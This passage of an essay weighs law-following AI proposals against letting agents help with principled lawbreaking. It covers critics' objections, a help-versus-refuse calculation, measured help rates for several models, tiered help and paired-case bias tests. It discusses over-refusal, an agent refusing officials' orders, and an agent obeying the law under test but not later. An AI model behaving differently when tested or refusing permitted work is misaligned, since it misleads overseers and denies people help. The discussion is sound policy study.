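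The proposal covers only some laws, giving priority to constitutional law, the core of criminal law and basic tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence. It would also let agents take some actions that might turn out to be illegal. Where the law is unclear, an agent might predict what a court would decide, though nobody could have done so reliably on the morning of King's Birmingham march.

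O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law currently imposes duties only on persons, so telling an AI agent to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to follow it. O'Keefe therefore proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue most strongly for the requirement when AI agents work for governments, and are unsure how far it should extend to private users. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged, and he can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person and the state may be immune. Human officials can also refuse to go along with a would-be dictator, and replacing them with AI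 henchmen would remove that protection.

This focus on government fits the history of massive resistance. An agent bound by constitutional law could have predicted that the courts would strike down the statute that closed Norfolk's schools, and refused to prepare the closure orders. But an agent working for a federal marshal in 1851 could not have refused to trace a fugitive slave on the same ground.

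The proposal is less clear about advice. The working version of *Law-Following AI* (2025) asks whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech would allow a ban on AI agents advising people how to commit a crime. A chatbot that explains how activists ran the sit-ins takes no illegal action itself, so the proposal may not apply to it.

### Why the law and not the company's values

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a more legitimate constraint on an AI agent than its developer's values. Their example of what can go wrong is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and refused to draw a white couple. Critics concluded that AI companies were building their staff's politics into their products. The article also cites research finding that models' stated views are closest to the centre-left.

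Elected representatives make the law, and courts can check it. People mostly agree on where to find it, and there is a procedure for settling disputes about what it means. Ethics has nothing comparable. The argument should appeal to people on both sides of a moral dispute who don't want a company to decide it for them.

But it depends on who took part in making the law. O'Keefe and colleagues write that American laws need the support of something like a supermajority and so reflect wide social agreement. Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act under that same requirement, but the people it would send back to slavery had no vote.

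In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) makes the related criticism that laws can lag behind social change and carry the biases of dominant groups. She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows only the letter will look for loopholes, as Prince Edward County did in 1959 when it closed its public schools to avoid desegregating them. To follow the spirit, an agent has to work out what a law is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disagreements about values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

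She is right that some moral judgement comes back, though perhaps less than she suggests. Judges of different politics interpret the same statutes and often agree. O'Keefe and colleagues also allow agents to reason morally, and present the law as the main, but not necessarily the only, constraint on what a user may order. Hernandez Delgado's technical objection may be more serious. Companies cannot reliably make an AI agent follow any set of rules, and an agent might obey the law during testing and break it later.

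*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats the law as a minimum standard for AI systems. O'Keefe contributed to this paper, which goes further than his own on unjust laws. It says that a robustly aligned system will clearly not comply with laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination, but warns that systems that choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law.

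Kolt and colleagues suggest that international human rights could guide the choice. These would help somewhat today, and would have counted against segregation after the Universal Declaration of 1948. But a farmer in 1851 had no such declaration, and people on both sides of the abortion dispute claim that human rights support their position.

### Room to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve. They cite Custers (2023), who worries in *The right to break the law?* about technology that makes the law impossible to break. A speed bump, for example, enforces a speed limit with no police officer for a driver to argue with. Custers compares disobedience to genetic variation. Small departures from the rules show lawmakers that a rule may no longer be fair, and without them lawmakers have fewer alternatives to select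 from.

Schneier on Security's *The Value of Breaking the Law* uses Minnesota as an example. The state legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, few people in the state would have known an openly gay couple, and voters would probably not have come to accept same-sex marriage.

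The analogy supports leaving room for disobedience, but it does not show whom to help. Segregationists who defied *Brown* also supplied variation. Natural selection keeps whatever survives, and the period after *Plessy* shows that an unjust practice can survive in law for decades. Custers's argument is therefore strongest against technology that prevents all disobedience. A chatbot that declines to plan a sit-in leaves students free to plan it themselves, as they did in 1960. But if people came to rely on AI agents to book transport, send messages and move money, a refusal would start to make disobedience itself harder, as a speed bump does. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) reports a similar argument about digital institutions, that moving an activity online should not remove people's ability to disobey.

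The working version of *Law-Following AI* also raises the danger that, in an autocracy, agents that strictly follow the law could help the state watch dissidents and stop them from resisting. The published version leaves this off its list of open questions. The article's argument about human officials makes the danger more worrying, because an autocrat who replaces officials with law-following agents removes the people who might have refused an unjust but legal order, as the Boston police captain Joseph Hayes did when he resigned in 1854.

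Even in a democracy, law-following AI agents would give courts a new kind of power. If one trial judge could change how every such agent reads a statute, a mistaken ruling would immediately affect all of them. The judge who banned King's march, by comparison, could not make every printer and driver in Alabama refuse him service. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over how agents should read a statute to panels of randomly chosen judges.

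In August 2025 more than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records several criticisms. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Designers would have to choose a method of interpreting the law, and agents would then apply that choice automatically on a large scale. An agent might also learn to refuse men more often than women because men commit more violent crimes. The proceedings conclude that the case for the proposal is stronger for government users than for private ones. That seems right, because officials who use AI agents have more power than most people and lawsuits deter them less.

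### When helping does more good than refusing everyone

A company that doesn't want its model to simply follow the law needs some idea of how accurate the model's moral judgement must be. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a model receives 100 requests to help break a law on principle, and 20 of them serve just causes. Helping with a just cause does 5 units of good, and helping with an unjust one does 3 units of harm.

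| What the model does | Good done | Harm done | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps everyone | 100 | 240 | −140 |
| Helps 70% of just causes and 20% of unjust ones | 70 | 48 | +22 |
| Helps 70% of just causes and 30% of unjust ones | 70 | 72 | −2 |

The model in the last row is still more than twice as likely to help a just cause as an unjust one, but it does slightly more harm than good because unjust requests are four times as common.

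To find the general condition, let b be the share of requests that serve just causes, B the good done by helping one, and H the harm done by helping an unjust one. If the model helps a proportion p of the just requests and q of the unjust ones, its average score per request is bpB − (1 − b)qH. That is greater than zero, and so better than refusing everyone, when

p/q > (1 − b)H / (bB)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is (0.8 × 3) / (0.2 × 5) = 2.4. Helping 70% of just causes and 20% of the others gives a ratio of 3.5, which is above this threshold. Helping 70% and 30% gives 2.33, which is just below it. The threshold depends heavily on how many requests serve just causes. If only 5 in 100 did, it would rise to 11.4. If half did, it would fall to 0.6, and even helping everyone, which gives a ratio of 1, would be better than refusing everyone.

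Pattison and colleagues measured help rates that show how this condition might apply to real models. In the table, requests to break defective rules count as just, requests to break sound rules count as unjust, and everything else keeps the invented values.

| Model | Ratio of help rates | Score per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 configurations | 24.6 / 4.2 = 5.9 | +14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8 / 3.8 = 10.2 | +29.7 |
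| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.1 / 2.9 = 11.4 | +26.1 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 9.7 / 0.0, no upper limit | +9.7 |
| Grok-4 | 58.0 / 33.5 = 1.7 | −22.4 |

On these assumptions, Grok-4 would do more harm than a model that refused everyone. GPT-5.4 never helped anyone break a sound rule, which gives it a high ratio, but it scores lower than Gemini and Claude because it refused so many people who deserved help.

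These ratios would probably be lower for real causes. The experiment included only injustices that a moderate person would recognise at once, and the people who wanted to break sound rules were mostly not defending a principle. The courteous segregationist would argue more persuasively than they did. If a model could not tell just causes from unjust ones at all, p would equal q and the ratio would be 1. The company would then have no reason to let the model choose which causes to help, and would have to choose between helping everyone and refusing everyone.

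### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes the number of mistakes but not how they are distributed. Suppose the 80 unjust requests come from ten movements, with eight requests from each. A hundred human helpers who each make occasional mistakes might fulfill 16 of those requests, one or two from each movement. A model that misjudges two movements and refuses the other eight also fulfills 16. Its score is the same, but two unjust movements get everything they ask for. The white historians' consensus of 1940 shows that educated people can share a moral mistake for decades, and a model trained on their books might well have repeated it.

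The total can hide political bias in the same way. Suppose ten of the 20 just requests come from liberals and ten from conservatives. One model helps all ten liberals and four of the conservatives, while another helps seven of each. Both have helped with 70% of the just requests, and both would score +22 if they also helped with 20% of the unjust requests, but the conservatives would have good reason to complain about the first model.

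A more basic difficulty is deciding which requests belong among the 20. Kilpatrick would have put the lunch-counter students among the 80, and people who disagree about abortion would sort blockaders and doctors in opposite ways. They would also disagree about B and H, since each side thinks the other's lawbreaking does grave harm. A company can use the calculation to work out how reliable its model's judgement needs to be, but it can only measure that reliability against moral judgements somebody has already made.

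Once people knew how the model worked, those with unjust causes would learn to describe them the way people with just causes do, which would raise q. Anyone the model refuses can also rephrase and try again, so the help rate for a single request may understate how often people eventually get help.

### Help by degrees

A company can give everyone some kinds of help, withhold others from everyone, and make difficult judgements about causes only in the remaining cases. It therefore does not have to choose between refusing everyone and judging every cause.

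| Kind of help | Who gets it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, legal options and the strongest arguments | Everyone | The penalty for trespass; how to apply for a march permit; the best case for and against a tax strike |
| Planning an open, peaceful breach that leaves other people's rights intact | Needs a further decision | A lunch-counter sit-in; the courteous segregationist's sit-in in the road |
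| Planning violence, or a way to stop people from exercising their rights | Nobody | An attack on a clinic; blocking a school door |

The first row requires the least moral judgement from a model. The model can tell a blockader what the FACE Act punishes and where she may lawfully hold a vigil, and tell a patient where abortion is legal. It can give each cause its strongest argument without inventing one for the strawman theory.

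Models already lean towards this kind of help. Pattison and colleagues found that models often recommend official channels instead of helping people get round a rule. They count this as failing to help, but the value of the advice depends on what those channels offer. Refusing one couple and letting them sue would have been good advice for San Francisco's clerk in 2004. Advice to use official channels would have been useless to a fugitive in 1851, because the law offered her nothing. Equal access to legal options is therefore most useful to people the law already treats fairly.

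The ban on helping with violence or obstruction removes much of the risk, and most causes can do without such help. But the ban would have denied help to the armed residents of Christiana. Like Dworkin's test, it also depends on which rights count, and a model that counts only legal rights must refuse to help the farmer who wants to hide a fugitive.

The same difficulty arises with abortion, where a model that helps only one side break the law has taken a position on whether the unborn have rights. To leave the question open, it can limit both sides to the help in the first row. This applies the same rule to both sides, but its effects differ. Information about clinics in other states may be most of what one patient needs but useless to another who can't travel. A blockader who keeps to the law can't stop any abortions that morning.

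The middle row treats lawbreaking that does little direct harm separately because, once the model refuses violent and obstructive requests, helping an unjust cause should do less harm. If H drops from 3 to 1 in the earlier calculation and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold drops from 2.4 to 0.8. Helping everyone then scores +20, so the company might reasonably help both the students and the courteous segregationist. But B might fall too, because the model would also refuse some urgent requests for just causes. If that happened, or if the company could not accept helping a segregationist at all, it would have to let the model consider the merits of each cause.

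A model should also be more cautious when the user holds public office. It often can't check who someone is, but few people other than officials need a draft order closing a school. It can suggest that the official step aside or resign instead. This caution should extend to legal acts, such as drafting a new Stanley Plan.

### Testing with paired cases

Even a fair rule does little good if a model applies it more generously to one side. A paired-case test can detect this. The closest existing method is Anthropic's test for political even-handedness, though Axios's *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the company admits there is no agreed definition of political bias.

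Testers measuring help with lawbreaking would first have to decide what counts as help. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, when grading a sample of answers, sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Such an evasion could easily hide unequal treatment of two protest movements. Pattison and colleagues' stricter definition, which counts only help the user can act on, would suit this purpose better.

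Testers could then count the pairs in which only one side got help. Suppose a model answers 200 pairs about abortion, and in 40 of them it helps one side but not the other. If the model had no bias, each side should get help in about 20 of those 40. A split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10, in either direction, would happen by chance only about once in 450 such tests, so it would be good evidence that the cause was affecting the model's answers, provided the testers had matched the requests well.

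The same design can check other parts of the rule. Testers can keep the cause fixed and change the user from a man to a woman, which addresses the worry about unequal refusals raised at the Cambridge workshop. They can also change a private citizen into a governor, or a peaceful sit-in into a blockade, and a model fails if it treats both requests alike. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* covers only text and leaves out web search. Tests of AI agents would also need to cover actions, because an agent could write equally polite replies to two groups and then book buses for only one of them.

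A paired-case test can't show whether two causes deserve equal treatment. Testers could publish two lists for people to challenge, one of causes for which they expect equal treatment, such as abortion, and one of causes for which they expect a difference, such as segregation. But in 1851 a cautious company would probably have put slavery on the first list, and its model would have passed the test by giving the slaveholder and the fugitive the same help.
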